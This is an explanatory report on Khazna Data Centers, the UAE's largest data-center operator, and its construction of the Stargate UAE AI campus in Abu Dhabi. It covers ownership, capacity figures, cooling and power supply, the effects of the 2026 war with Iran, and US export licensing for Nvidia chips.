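# Khazna Data Centers and the building of Stargate UAE

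## What is Khazna, who owns it, and what does it run?

Khazna Data Centers is the largest data-center operator in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It builds and runs buildings where other companies keep their computers, mostly in Abu Dhabi and Dubai. Its majority owner is G42, an artificial intelligence (AI) company in Abu Dhabi. Khazna's biggest project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster of AI computers that it is building for G42 on a new campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI among the partners. Khazna's older business, housing computers for cloud and telecom companies, is much smaller but accounted for everything it had running at the start of 2026.

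### How a wholesale data center works

Khazna is a wholesale operator. It leases whole halls or buildings, with power and cooling, to a few large tenants who bring their own computers. (A retail data center rents single cabinets or cages to many small customers.) Rent generally depends more on electric power than on floor area. A tenant reserves kilowatts of capacity, usually for years, and pays for them every month whether or not its machines use them. The electricity bill is normally extra. The landlord therefore needs long-term tenants to fill its halls, and loses money if it builds too far ahead of demand.

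Khazna handles finding land and power, design, construction, and operation of its data centers, according to Intelligent CIO Middle East (2024). Utilities supply the electricity. For example, the Emirates Water and Electricity Company supplies Khazna's AUH6 building in Abu Dhabi, according to Barakat (2025), an analyst at S&P Global. Tenants supply the servers and the chips in them, and sell the services that run on them, as Microsoft does with its Azure cloud. Some tenants are data-center companies themselves, such as the American company Equinix, which leases space from Khazna in Dubai and Abu Dhabi. G42 also owns a cloud company, Core42, so the group has both a landlord business and a tenant business.

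Data center size is usually measured in megawatts (MW) of IT capacity, the maximum power available to the computers alone. Actual use can be lower, and capacity does not directly measure how much computing gets done, since newer chips do more with the same power. Cooling and electrical losses are extra, and power usage effectiveness (PUE) accounts for them by dividing the site's total power by the power its computers use. Intelligent CIO Middle East gave a PUE of 1.4 for Khazna, so at full load 100 MW of computers would take about 140 MW from the grid. For comparison, Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that all the data centers in the UAE used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 340 MW, cooling included.

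### Owners

Khazna was founded in 2012 with money from Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign investment company, which took a majority stake. The telecom operator du held 26% until 2020, when it agreed to sell its stake for 800 million dirhams, or about $218 million (Khan, *Du signs Dh800m data centre stake sale deal with Technology Holding Company*). The buyer already held the other 74%.

Later that year Mubadala transferred Khazna and Injazat, an IT services company, to G42 and became a minority shareholder in G42 as part of the deal. G42 was only two years old at the time. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is a son of the UAE's founder and has been the country's national security adviser since 2016.

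Khazna then became the market leader through a merger. In October 2021, G42 and the telecom group Etisalat, now called e&, agreed to combine twelve data centers under the Khazna name, with G42 owning 60% and Etisalat 40% (Khazna, *Etisalat Group and G42 join forces*, 2021). By June 2022 the merger was complete and another 13 data centers were under construction, according to W.Media's *UAE* (2022).

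e& did not stay long. In early 2025 it agreed to sell its 40% to G42 for $2.2 billion, and expected a capital gain of $1.4 billion before royalty and tax, according to the stock-market disclosure reported by Reddy, in *e& to sell 40% stake in Khazna for $2.2 billion*. The price puts the whole company at about $5.5 billion. The sale has since closed, as EnterpriseAM's *e& successfully exists Khazna* confirmed, so e& is no longer an owner. It is still a major tenant and a business partner.

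Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, and MGX, an AI investment company that the Abu Dhabi government set up in 2024, became minority shareholders as e& left. G42 kept the majority. Khazna (2025) announced the new shareholders on March 26, 2025 but did not give the size of either stake.

Both new investors already had ties to G42, Khazna's majority owner. Silver Lake owned part of G42, according to the trade publication MEED. Sheikh Tahnoun, a senior state official, chairs both G42 and MGX, one of Khazna's minority holders, as Data Center Dynamics reported in *UAE telco e& to sell its stake in Khazna Data Centers*. MGX's founding partners were G42 and Mubadala, so Mubadala, Khazna's first backer, still has an indirect interest in the company. MGX raised a $49 billion fund for AI deals in July 2026, according to Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues in *Middle East's data centre push endures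 under the cloud of war*, though nothing links that fund specifically to Khazna.

### 250 megawatts or 360?

Khazna's size is less certain than its ownership. In October 2025 its chief technology officer, Abdulmajeed Harmoodi, told the state news agency WAM that the company had about 250 MW in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, and that projects under construction would add 400 MW. Zawya (2025) carried the interview and described the combined 650 MW as "total operational capacity", although 400 MW of it was still under construction. In the same month Barakat put the operating capacity at over 360 MW in 25 facilities. *Building AI's Backbone in the Middle East*, Tostevin's interview with the chief executive, Hassan Alnaqbi, published in Newsweek that year, described Khazna as a half-gigawatt company, up from 28 MW in 2021.

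Alnaqbi had already given the 360 MW figure a year earlier to Cabral (2024), in *Abu Dhabi's Khazna unveils UAE's largest data centre*, along with a forecast of 850 MW by 2029. It is far more likely that the two executives were counting different things than that Khazna lost almost a third of its capacity during a building boom. The 360 MW may be the total power of the sites and the 250 MW the part that reaches the computers, since 250 times the PUE of 1.4 is 350, though that may be a coincidence. Harmoodi may instead have left out smaller sites, or halls that were finished but empty. The half-gigawatt figure presumably includes some capacity that was still under construction.

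The best single figure to use is probably Harmoodi's 250 MW, with his name and the date attached, because he separated the capacity that was running from the capacity that was not. It also appears to be the newest count in megawatts. The newest site count is from February 2026, when Khazna claimed more than 30 data centers in a release carried by Mid-East.Info's *Khazna Sets a New Standard for Mission-Critical Data Center Operations* (2026). The site counts also conflict, since Khazna was already claiming 30 operational facilities in early 2025, months before Barakat's count of 25.

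Khazna had only about 160 MW under construction in April 2025, according to MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects*. Most of the increase to 400 MW probably comes from the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, where the research group Epoch AI estimates that land clearing began in June 2025. Harmoodi did not give a breakdown of the 400 MW.

Sources usually put Khazna's share of the UAE market at a little over 70%; MEED gave 73% in 2025. If that is a share of megawatts, the whole market had between 340 and 490 MW, depending on which of the two capacity figures is used. But it could equally be a share of leased space, or of the wholesale market alone, and the percentage means little unless we know which. Barakat is more cautious and calls Khazna the largest wholesale provider in the country.

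Barakat considers Khazna's closest competitor to be Gulf Data Hub, a Dubai company that Tarek Al Ashram founded in 2012 and that also works mainly wholesale. In January 2025 it signed a partnership with the American investment firm KKR under which the two committed more than $5 billion to data centers across the Gulf. Barakat also sees a weakness in Khazna's wholesale-only model, because rivals that also rent in small lots could reach a wider range of customers.

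### What AI changes in a building

Two of Khazna's buildings show the difference. AUH6, in the Masdar City district of Abu Dhabi, opened in February 2024 with 31.8 MW of IT capacity. QAJ1, in the emirate of Ajman, has a planned capacity of 100 MW in 20 halls of 5 MW each. QAJ1 would have about three times the capacity of AUH6, but the more important change is the power supplied to each rack, the tall cabinet that holds the servers.

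Almost all the electricity a computer draws turns into heat, which has to be removed. Barakat found that Khazna's Abu Dhabi sites run at roughly 8 kilowatts (kW) per rack on average. AUH6 can support up to 17.5 kW per rack, which air cooling can handle. Walls of fans there push cool air through the halls, and enclosures keep the hot exhaust from mixing with it. At 8 kW per rack, the building's full capacity would power about 4,000 racks.

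Racks for training large AI models draw far more power because their chips have to exchange data very quickly, so engineers pack them close together. BriefGlance's *Khazna's 100MW Liquid-Cooled AI Data Hub Sets New Standard in the UAE* (2026), an automated summary of a Khazna release, reports that a single rack can pass 40 kW and approach or exceed 100 kW. One 5 MW hall at QAJ1 could power 625 racks at AUH6's typical load, but only 50 at 100 kW. Moving enough air to cool those 50 becomes impractical. Liquid carries far more heat than the same volume of air, and in the most direct designs it flows through metal plates fixed to the chips.

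QAJ1's design includes liquid cooling for this reason, according to a February 2026 Khazna release on Business Wire. The release announced a Tier III certificate for the design. Tier III is a reliability grade from the Uptime Institute, an industry body. It requires that staff be able to take any component out of service for maintenance without shutting down the computers. The certificate covers only the plans, and the finished building needs a separate one.

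Alnaqbi told Tostevin that liquid cooling "can save up to 70% of energy". He presumably meant the energy used for cooling, because at a PUE of 1.4 everything other than the computers takes only about 29% of the site's power. That would still be a large saving, lowering the PUE to about 1.12 if cooling made up all of the overhead. He added that the water would be treated sewage rather than drinking water, which matters in a desert.

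Under a 2025 partnership with the chip supplier Nvidia, Khazna's future data centers are to follow designs that Nvidia has certified, starting with halls for its Blackwell chips, according to EnterpriseAM's *Khazna, Nvidia to build AI data centers across MEA*.

### The buildings due in 2026

Apart from Stargate UAE and the work for Microsoft, Khazna had three buildings due in 2026. It does not appear to have announced the opening of any of them by early December.

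| Building | IT capacity | First date given | Latest date given | Last reported state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUH8, Masdar City | about 30 MW | August 2026 | August 2026 | under construction, August 2026 |
| AUH4, Mafraq, Abu Dhabi | about 30 MW | mid-2026 | late December 2026 | under construction |
| QAJ1, Ajman | 100 MW, of which 30 MW in the first phase | third quarter of 2025 | December 2026, first phase only | under construction, April 2026 |

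AUH8 is an extension of the AUH6 site, budgeted at $300 million, that will raise the site's capacity from 32 to 62 MW, according to the trade magazine OGN. Its scheduled date has passed, and Data Center Map's *Khazna AUH8* still listed it as under construction in August 2026, but such directories lag, and the building may have opened without an announcement. AUH4 is not yet late by its current schedule, though Data Center Dynamics noted that it was once planned for mid-2026.

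QAJ1 has slipped the most. When Khazna announced it in October 2024, the UAE government gave the third quarter of 2025 as the date, while MEED's *Khazna announces first AI-enhanced data centre in UAE* (2024) reported a 15-month schedule, which would have run to about January 2026. Epoch AI puts the delay at over a year. The December 2026 date covers only the first phase, which is 30 MW according to Jain's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project* (2026). If all three buildings meet their latest dates, they will add about 90 MW in 2026, rather than the headline 160 MW. Alnaqbi told Tostevin that AI had changed what is asked of him ("They need it now, maximum six months"), but QAJ1's first phase will have taken at least 26 months from its announcement.

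In 2025 Khazna arranged a $2.62 billion loan from Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and First Abu Dhabi Bank to pay for its building program, with up to ten years to repay. MEED reported that the money would support two data centers in Abu Dhabi, one in Dubai and QAJ1. The Dubai project, in Dubai Production City, was valued at $408 million and still at the bidding stage. AUH8's budget comes to about $10 million per megawatt. At that rate, the loan would cover about 260 MW of buildings, excluding the tenants' computers. This is a rough estimate, since a liquid-cooled building may cost more.

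No later borrowing by Khazna is known. Zawya's *UAE's Core42 secures $550mln to expand AI infrastructure* reported that HSBC's $550 million loan in 2026 went to Core42, a G42 company, for computing in the United States and Europe.

### Who runs the sites

Until recently, outside contractors did much of the daily work in Khazna's data centers. In February 2026 the company announced that it had moved operations in-house under a unit named NexOps, whose staff had grown from 20 to more than 230 in under a year. The move makes sense because a wholesale tenant cannot fix the cooling itself, and a few minutes' failure in a hall full of AI chips is expensive. Khazna now ties work orders to training, so only staff with the right certificate may do a critical job. It is also installing monitoring software from Presight, another G42 company, to predict faults in power and cooling equipment.

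Khazna credits the new unit with a recorded injury rate of zero and a PUE improvement of about 2.3%, both self-reported figures. If the PUE started at its 2024 level of 1.4, it would fall to roughly 1.37, a useful gain but modest compared with what Alnaqbi expects from liquid cooling.

### The Microsoft expansion

Khazna's largest known order outside Stargate UAE comes from Microsoft, which is also an investor in G42. In November 2025 Microsoft and G42 announced 200 MW of new data-center capacity in the UAE, which Khazna is to deliver, with the first part coming online before the end of 2026. Zawya carried their joint release as *Microsoft and G42 accelerate UAE's digital future with major data centre expansion*. By Harmoodi's figures, the order would nearly double Khazna's operating capacity.

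The 200 MW expansion is part of Microsoft's $15.2 billion commitment to the UAE, with $7.3 billion for the period to the end of 2025 and $7.9 billion for 2026 to 2029, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft, G42 announce 200-megawatt UAE data center expansion*. That sum covers more than the Khazna contract. Chambers lists the expansion and the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE as separate projects, although they have the same capacity and nearly the same due date.

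It is unclear how far construction of the Microsoft halls has progressed, as neither company seems to have published a report on it. In 2026, drones damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE during a war with Iran. Khazna told Fattah and colleagues in September that it had seen no slowdown "in customer demand or confidence", but a landlord with several hundred megawatts under construction would be unlikely to admit to one. Microsoft declined to comment.

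## What is Khazna building at Stargate UAE, and how far has it got?

Khazna is building two data centers in the desert outside Abu Dhabi, with room for 200 MW of AI computers in total. They are the first fifth of Stargate UAE, which is supposed to reach 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, and is itself the first fifth of a 5 GW campus. Both buildings are due by the end of 2026, but no public source confirms that either was running by early December. Epoch AI's latest published satellite image, from November 2025, shows no clear sign of work on any other data centers.

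### Three projects, one inside another

Presidents Donald Trump and Mohamed bin Zayed unveiled the campus, officially the UAE–US AI Campus, in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. G42 was to build it on 10 square miles and operate it with American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A week later, G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco announced Stargate UAE, named after OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank's data-center venture in the United States. They expected the first 200 MW to go live in 2026.

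Khazna designs and constructs the buildings. Its parent, G42, commissions them and appears to be paying for them. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster, Nvidia will supply its GB300 systems, and Cisco will provide networking and security, according to Mohamed bin Zayed's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), the launch statement on the president's website. SoftBank is a partner with no stated task.

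Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI will use them. That would differ from Khazna's normal business, in which tenants bring their own computers. G42 would be renting out computing power as well as space, and if OpenAI needed less computing power than planned, G42 would be left with expensive chips that lose value quickly.

The other 4 GW are for American hyperscalers (the very large cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers. In October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and the chip companies AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm about joining the campus, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Part of the pitch is location, since nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the UAE. Light in an optical fiber covers that distance in about 16 milliseconds, so a chatbot's users would hardly notice the delay.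 Being near users is an advantage only if the campus spends much of its time answering their requests, because training a model can be done anywhere.

The size of the site is uncertain. One figure is ten square miles (26 square kilometers), but Kamel, in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, gave 19.2 square kilometers. The meaning of "Phase 1" also varies. The Commerce Department used it for the whole 1 GW cluster, while Alnaqbi, Khazna's chief executive, uses it for the first 200 MW, one of the cluster's five phases.

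### $10 billion or $30 billion?

In September 2026, Reuters put the cost of the 1 GW cluster at $30 billion without giving a source. The events company Informa Connect puts the same 1 GW at "up to $10 billion". G42 and OpenAI disclosed no cost at the launch, as IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* noted, and G42's announcement still gives none, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

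The most likely explanation for the gap is that the lower figure leaves out the computers. At about $10 million per megawatt, the rate for Khazna's AUH8 building, 1 GW would cost $10 billion. Epoch AI, which includes the chips, estimates $7.6 billion for the first 200 MW and $37.9 billion for the full gigawatt, or about $38 million per megawatt. By these figures, the computers make up almost three quarters of the total. But nobody has published a breakdown of either the $10 billion or the $30 billion, so this explanation is a guess.

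Both figures may also be out of date. Paul Bloch, co-founder of the data-storage company DDN, told Semafor in May 2026 that large builds that had cost $100 million five months earlier probably cost $200 to $250 million by then. DDN sells to G42, so Bloch should know the market, though storage prices may have risen much faster than construction costs. The first 200 MW is partly protected from price rises because G42 had already ordered the equipment with the longest delivery times in 2025, but the next 800 MW may not be.

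### Building before the design is finished

Khazna started building Stargate UAE before the design was finished, though builders usually complete the design first. In October 2025, G42 reported that structural work was well advanced while engineers were still finalizing the mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress*. Overlapping design and construction saves months, but a late change to the cooling or wiring can mean tearing out finished work.

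Khazna is saving time in two other ways. Factories make parts of the building as modules while crews work on the structure, so the crews then only have to connect them. Khazna also ordered large transformers, switchgear and generators early, because they can take a year or more to arrive and a finished hall can't operate without them. By October 2025 the project had bought all such equipment and received the first mechanical systems.

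The halls have to handle very dense racks. The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* reported that the first 200 MW would probably hold 100,000 Nvidia chips. The research firm TrendForce estimates that a GB300 rack of 72 chips draws about 140 kW, according to a press release on IT Business Net, *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country Forecast* (2026). At that rate, 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 racks and draw just under 200 MW, which matches the announced capacity. Each rack would draw about 17 times as much as a typical one in Khazna's existing Abu Dhabi buildings. Epoch AI lists the cooling method as unknown, but at that density it almost has to be liquid.

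Khazna's buildings could be called "online" before they are full of chips. In November 2025 the US approved the sale to G42 of up to 35,000 GB300 chips or their equivalent, which by the same arithmetic would use only about 68 MW. Unless enough chips from later approvals arrive in time, Khazna could open both buildings two-thirds empty.

### A date that keeps moving within 2026

The most detailed progress report came on December 5, 2025, from Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads the sovereign investor Mubadala. He told a conference that more than 5,000 workers were on site, that they had poured over 100,000 cubic meters of concrete, and that the steelwork weighed one and a half times as much as the Eiffel Tower. He promised the first 200 MW for "some point in the third quarter" of 2026, a more precise date than the partners had given at the launch. Epoch AI's satellite image from three weeks earlier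 shows both buildings partly constructed, which gives his account some independent support.

In October, Alnaqbi had suggested a slower schedule. He spoke of building out "the first operational campus" over the next 18 to 24 months, which meant finishing between April and October 2027. He may have meant something larger than the first two buildings, since G42 was promising those for 2026 at the same time.

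In May 2026, a year after the unveiling, the UAE's embassy in Washington announced that the 200 MW would come online "very soon" and that a first batch of advanced chips had reached the UAE. In the statement, quoted in Mujtaba's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*, the embassy did not say that the chips were at the site. By June the target was "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In September Khazna said the target was the fourth quarter, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's Arabic version of a Bloomberg story.

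The third quarter passed without an opening, and the schedule slipped by up to three months, though no one announced a delay. The slip is small for a project of this size, and the schedule is still within the original promise of 2026. The war with Iran, which began in February, may have contributed. A G42 executive told Semafor in May that the conflict was keeping skilled workers from coming to the UAE. But Khazna's QAJ1 building in Ajman was late before the war, so the company may simply set optimistic dates.

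In late October EconoTimes reported that G42 still expected the 200 MW in 2026 but had not given a specific date. On November 18 Epoch AI listed the site as under construction with 0 MW running, and projected that both buildings would be operating in December. That projection is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch's latest image of the site was a year old by then and Epoch had judged the pace partly by comparison with the delayed QAJ1. The site could open in the last weeks of 2026, but a partial opening, or one in early 2027, would not be surprising.

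In October 2025, Alnaqbi's target was to finish the full gigawatt in three years, or by about October 2028. Epoch AI's median estimate is earlier, January 2028, but it depends on eight more 100 MW buildings being started within a few months of one another. Each would take about a year and a half to build, so most would have to be under way by mid-2026, and there is no public sign that they were. October 2028 is the safer date to use, though Alnaqbi set that target before the war.

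### Where the electricity would come from

At its full capacity of 5 GW, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). This is presumably based on the campus running at 5 GW all year, which would use 43.8 terawatt-hours (TWh). That is 25% of the roughly 173 TWh the whole country used in 2025, according to the Wood Mackenzie figures in the IT Business Net release.

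If the 5 GW refers to the computers alone, as the 200 MW apparently does, cooling and electrical losses would add to the power needed. The PUE (the ratio of total power to computing power) assumed in the release is 1.18, well below the 1.4 reported for Khazna in 2024.

| Part of the project | Computers only, TWh a year | Whole site at PUE 1.18, TWh a year | Share of 2025 UAE demand |
|---|---|---|---|
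| First 200 MW | 1.75 | 2.1 | 1.0–1.2% |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | 8.76 | 10.3 | 5.1–6.0% |
| Full campus, 5 GW | 43.8 | 51.7 | 25–30% |

These are upper limits, because no cluster runs at full load all year. At 70% of full load, the 1 GW cluster would use about 7.2 TWh. At roughly 85%, the whole campus, including cooling, would use a quarter of current demand, so Zanon's figure is reasonable if the campus is built and filled.

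Wood Mackenzie does not seem to expect that soon. In March 2026 it forecast that all the data centers in the UAE would use just over 6 TWh in 2030, about double the 2025 level. Stargate UAE alone would use more than that if it were complete and busy. According to the IT Business Net release, the forecast covers only the ordinary market, in which banks, telecom companies and cloud providers rent space. If so, it is weak evidence about the campus. If the forecast covers all data centers, Wood Mackenzie expected much less than 1 GW of Stargate UAE to be in use by 2030.

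Officially, the campus will run on nuclear, solar and gas power. Abu Dhabi had begun preparing before it announced the campus. In April 2025 two state companies, the power producer Taqa and the utility EWEC, confirmed a 36 billion dirham ($9.8 billion) program to support the emirate's AI and net-zero plans, according to MEED's *AI accelerates UAE power generation projects sector* (2025). The largest part is a solar plant due in 2027, with 5.2 GW of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries, which is supposed to deliver up to 1 GW around the clock. The panels need several times that capacity because they must collect a full day's energy, 24 gigawatt-hours, while the sun is up. The fully charged batteries could then supply 1 GW for 19 hours.

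The program also includes a 1 GW open-cycle gas plant at Al Dhafra. Open-cycle plants burn gas in a turbine and let the exhaust heat escape, which wastes fuel, but they start quickly and so suit backup use. MEED's *Abu Dhabi moves ahead with AI power plants* (2024) cites an industry source who described the plant's purpose as backup. Taqa and EWEC have since arranged its financing, according to Sustainability ME News' *TAQA, EWEC Reach Financial Close on 1 GW Al Dhafra Power Plant*.

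AIgazine, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes four gas turbines at the Stargate site itself. They would produce about 1 GW in the desert heat, down from a theoretical 1.3 GW, because turbines generate less power in hot, thin air. This may well be the Al Dhafra plant, since the size and general location match, so including both could count the same capacity twice.

If the gas plant serves only as backup, the program adds about 1 GW of dependable supply. That would nearly cover the roughly 1.18 GW that Stargate UAE would draw at full load, provided no other customer needs the power. The full campus would draw 5.9 GW, slightly more than the 5.6 GW capacity of Barakah, the country's only nuclear plant. MEED reported in 2025 that procurement for an expansion of Barakah could slip by a year or two. The first 200 MW should be much easier to supply, as it needs only about 236 MW from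 the grid. At first, the grid will have to supply it without the new solar plant, even on August nights, when demand for air conditioning is high and existing solar farms produce nothing.

### What the war hit

The war began with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran in February 2026. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March, and that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In July, after Iran announced that it had fired missiles at two Amazon sites in Bahrain, satellite images showed damage to both.

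No report names a Khazna data center, or Stargate UAE, among the sites that Iran hit. Khazna might prefer not to publicize minor damage, but a serious outage would be hard to hide because its customers include Microsoft and e&. People who spoke to Bloomberg said that the state-backed companies building the Stargate campus took measures to protect workers at the height of the fighting and kept building.

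Iran's armed forces nevertheless named Stargate UAE as a target in April, in a video that showed a map of its supposed location with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site's location had not been public. Two people confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also targeted. The base may bring better air defenses, but it also gives Iran a second reason to fire at the area. The danger had not passed by around the start of September, when Iran and the United States exchanged strikes again.

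### The reported redesign

On September 11, 2026, Reuters reported that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. Four of Reuters' six sources expected a network of data centers across the country instead of the single site. Officials were also considering putting some facilities underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat, but the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah have mountains. Three sources said the redesign included air defenses, with interceptors for drones and missiles and equipment to jam their electronics. Another mentioned blast-resistant concrete and extra backup for power and cooling.

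G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned, and that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review" to meet security and resilience standards. This does not rule out changes to the later phases. Two of the sources expected the first phase to continue where it is, with some added protection, and the rest to be spread out. OpenAI reported "good progress", SoftBank declined to comment, and Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and the UAE's technology ministry did not respond.

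It is unclear how much "the first phase" covers. Reuters used the term for the whole 1 GW cluster, and in that sense only the other 4 GW would move. If the two sources meant it as Alnaqbi does, 800 MW of Stargate UAE could move too.

The 5 GW layout is under review, but there is no evidence that the UAE has adopted a new plan. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan or how it would affect costs and timing, and neither the government nor G42 appears to have announced one since. The sources included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives briefed on the discussions, so some may have been describing options that Emirati leaders will reject.

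Splitting the campus across several sites would make it harder to destroy in one attack, but each new site would need its own power lines, cooling, guards and air defenses. Training a large model is easiest with all the chips close together, while several smaller sites can answer users' requests almost as well as one large site. Dispersal would therefore do less harm to the regional service described in the American announcement than to a giant training center.

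The expected tenants of the later buildings may matter more than the layout. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Bloomberg that Gulf funds can build data centers and supply the power, but without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies the projects could end up as high-tech real estate with no servers. OpenAI has scaled back its plans for other Stargate sites abroad and dropped the Stargate name from newer projects. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus reportedly no longer carries the name either, although OpenAI remains a partner there.

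## What does the United States require before chips can go there?

The US government controls where Nvidia's best chips go, so Khazna could finish a data center at Stargate UAE and have no chips to put in it. Until July 10, 2026, anyone shipping them to the UAE needed an export license from the Commerce Department. Since then, G42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, have been able to receive them there without one. G42's exemption ends on April 6, 2027 unless G42 becomes an American company by then. Shipments to most other companies in the UAE, apparently including Khazna, still need a license.

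### How a license works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licenses. The applicant must be in the United States and is usually the company selling the chips or servers. It tells BIS what it wants to ship, how much, who will receive the goods and who will use them. BIS normally consults the departments of Defense, State and Energy before it decides.

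BIS can attach conditions that last long after delivery. At KAUST, a Saudi university with a large supercomputer, the license required screening of users and controls on the AI models trained there, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026). (Alvarez & Marsal is a consultancy that oversees security at KAUST, and it discloses that its team earlier helped design G42's compliance system.)

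When G42 "gets a license", the seller normally holds it, and G42 is the named buyer that must meet its conditions. Khazna, as the landlord, only has to house the chips. An American cloud company can be both exporter and user, so BIS can hold it directly responsible for chips in its own halls abroad. That is probably one reason Washington approved American operators first. G42 was reportedly left out of the first approvals, and told Semafor in October 2025 that it could safely own the most advanced chips as well as house them (Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025)).

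The license requirement for the most advanced chips formally applies worldwide, but BIS enforces it only for certain groups of countries and for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The UAE was in one of these groups because of concerns about missile technology. Emirati officials accepted the security case for export controls but resented that classification, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*.

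### G42's break with China

G42 had close ties to Chinese companies and had to cut them before Washington would trust it with many chips. In December 2023, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it would phase out hardware purchases from Huawei, which had supplied servers and other data-center equipment (Fortune, 2023). Ending purchases is a smaller step than removing what is already installed, and G42 does not seem to have published an inventory of the Huawei equipment it still had.

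In 2024 G42 also sold its stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. According to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, the sale helped prepare the way for Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 that year.

According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025), US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had allegedly given Huawei technology that the Chinese military later used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. Responding to US concerns in general, Xiao told *Fortune* that G42 had always handled data carefully and let no sensitive information leak.

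UAE officials told CSIS that they were "decoupling" from China in AI while trying to keep wider economic ties with both China and the United States.

### What the two governments agreed

Microsoft's 2024 investment came with an assurance agreement, a set of binding promises to the American and Emirati governments about the security and use of the technology. The text of the agreement is not public. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* reports that the Biden administration supported the partnership while tightening controls on chip exports in general.

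On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide limits on AI chips. Two days later the two presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus, along with a government framework called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. In *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, a short summary from the U.S. Department of Commerce, the governments promised "robust US security standards" for the campus, a simpler process for Emirati funds investing in the United States, and a working group within 30 days. The department's announcement of the campus added that the UAE would take measures against diversion (the transfer of chips, or of access to them, to unauthorized users) and that the two countries would tighten checks on customers who rent the computers.

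In return, the UAE had to agree to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers, according to a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times. In a November 2025 statement from G42, Xiao said of the investment that the company would keep matching in the United States whatever it built at home. If he meant matching capacity, the full campus would commit the UAE to 5 GW in the United States, but he may have meant matching spending or something looser.

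It is hard to check whether the UAE is keeping that promise. The UAE Embassy describes the partnership as part of a $1.4 trillion economic and technology framework, but that sum covers far more than data centers. When the ambassador listed the UAE's American investments in November 2025, he included chip factories, energy systems and critical minerals (Al Otaiba, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, 2025). Neither government appears to have published a schedule for the data centers alone.

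### How far 35,000 chips would go

On November 19, 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and gave Humain, a Saudi AI company, the same allowance. Both approvals were conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements," which the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* did not list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was still "engaging with the companies" about those requirements, so some details may not have been final.

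The 35,000 chips allowed would use about 68 MW, about a third of the first 200 MW. This assumes about 1.94 kW per chip, including its share of the other equipment in the rack, based on TrendForce's estimate of rack power. At that rate, filling the full gigawatt would take about 514,000 chips.

These figures depend on what Commerce counted as a chip. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module that joins two of its AI processors to an ordinary processor. If Commerce meant modules, the allowance would be 70,000 AI processors drawing 136 MW, or two thirds of the building's capacity. Commerce's wording, "Blackwell chips (GB300s)", fits the lower count better, but either reading is possible.

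The United States also issued licenses to American operators. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that approvals from that September let it ship GB300s to the UAE with the combined computing power of 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. These chips were for Microsoft's own services. OpenAI and Oracle are the operators of Stargate UAE, and there seems to be no public figure for the chips they could bring in before July 2026.

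### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI and its supply chains. After the joint working group met on March 26, the State Department reaffirmed "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). By May the UAE's embassy had reported that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived, but it gave no number. No public source shows how many have arrived since, or how many are at the Stargate site.

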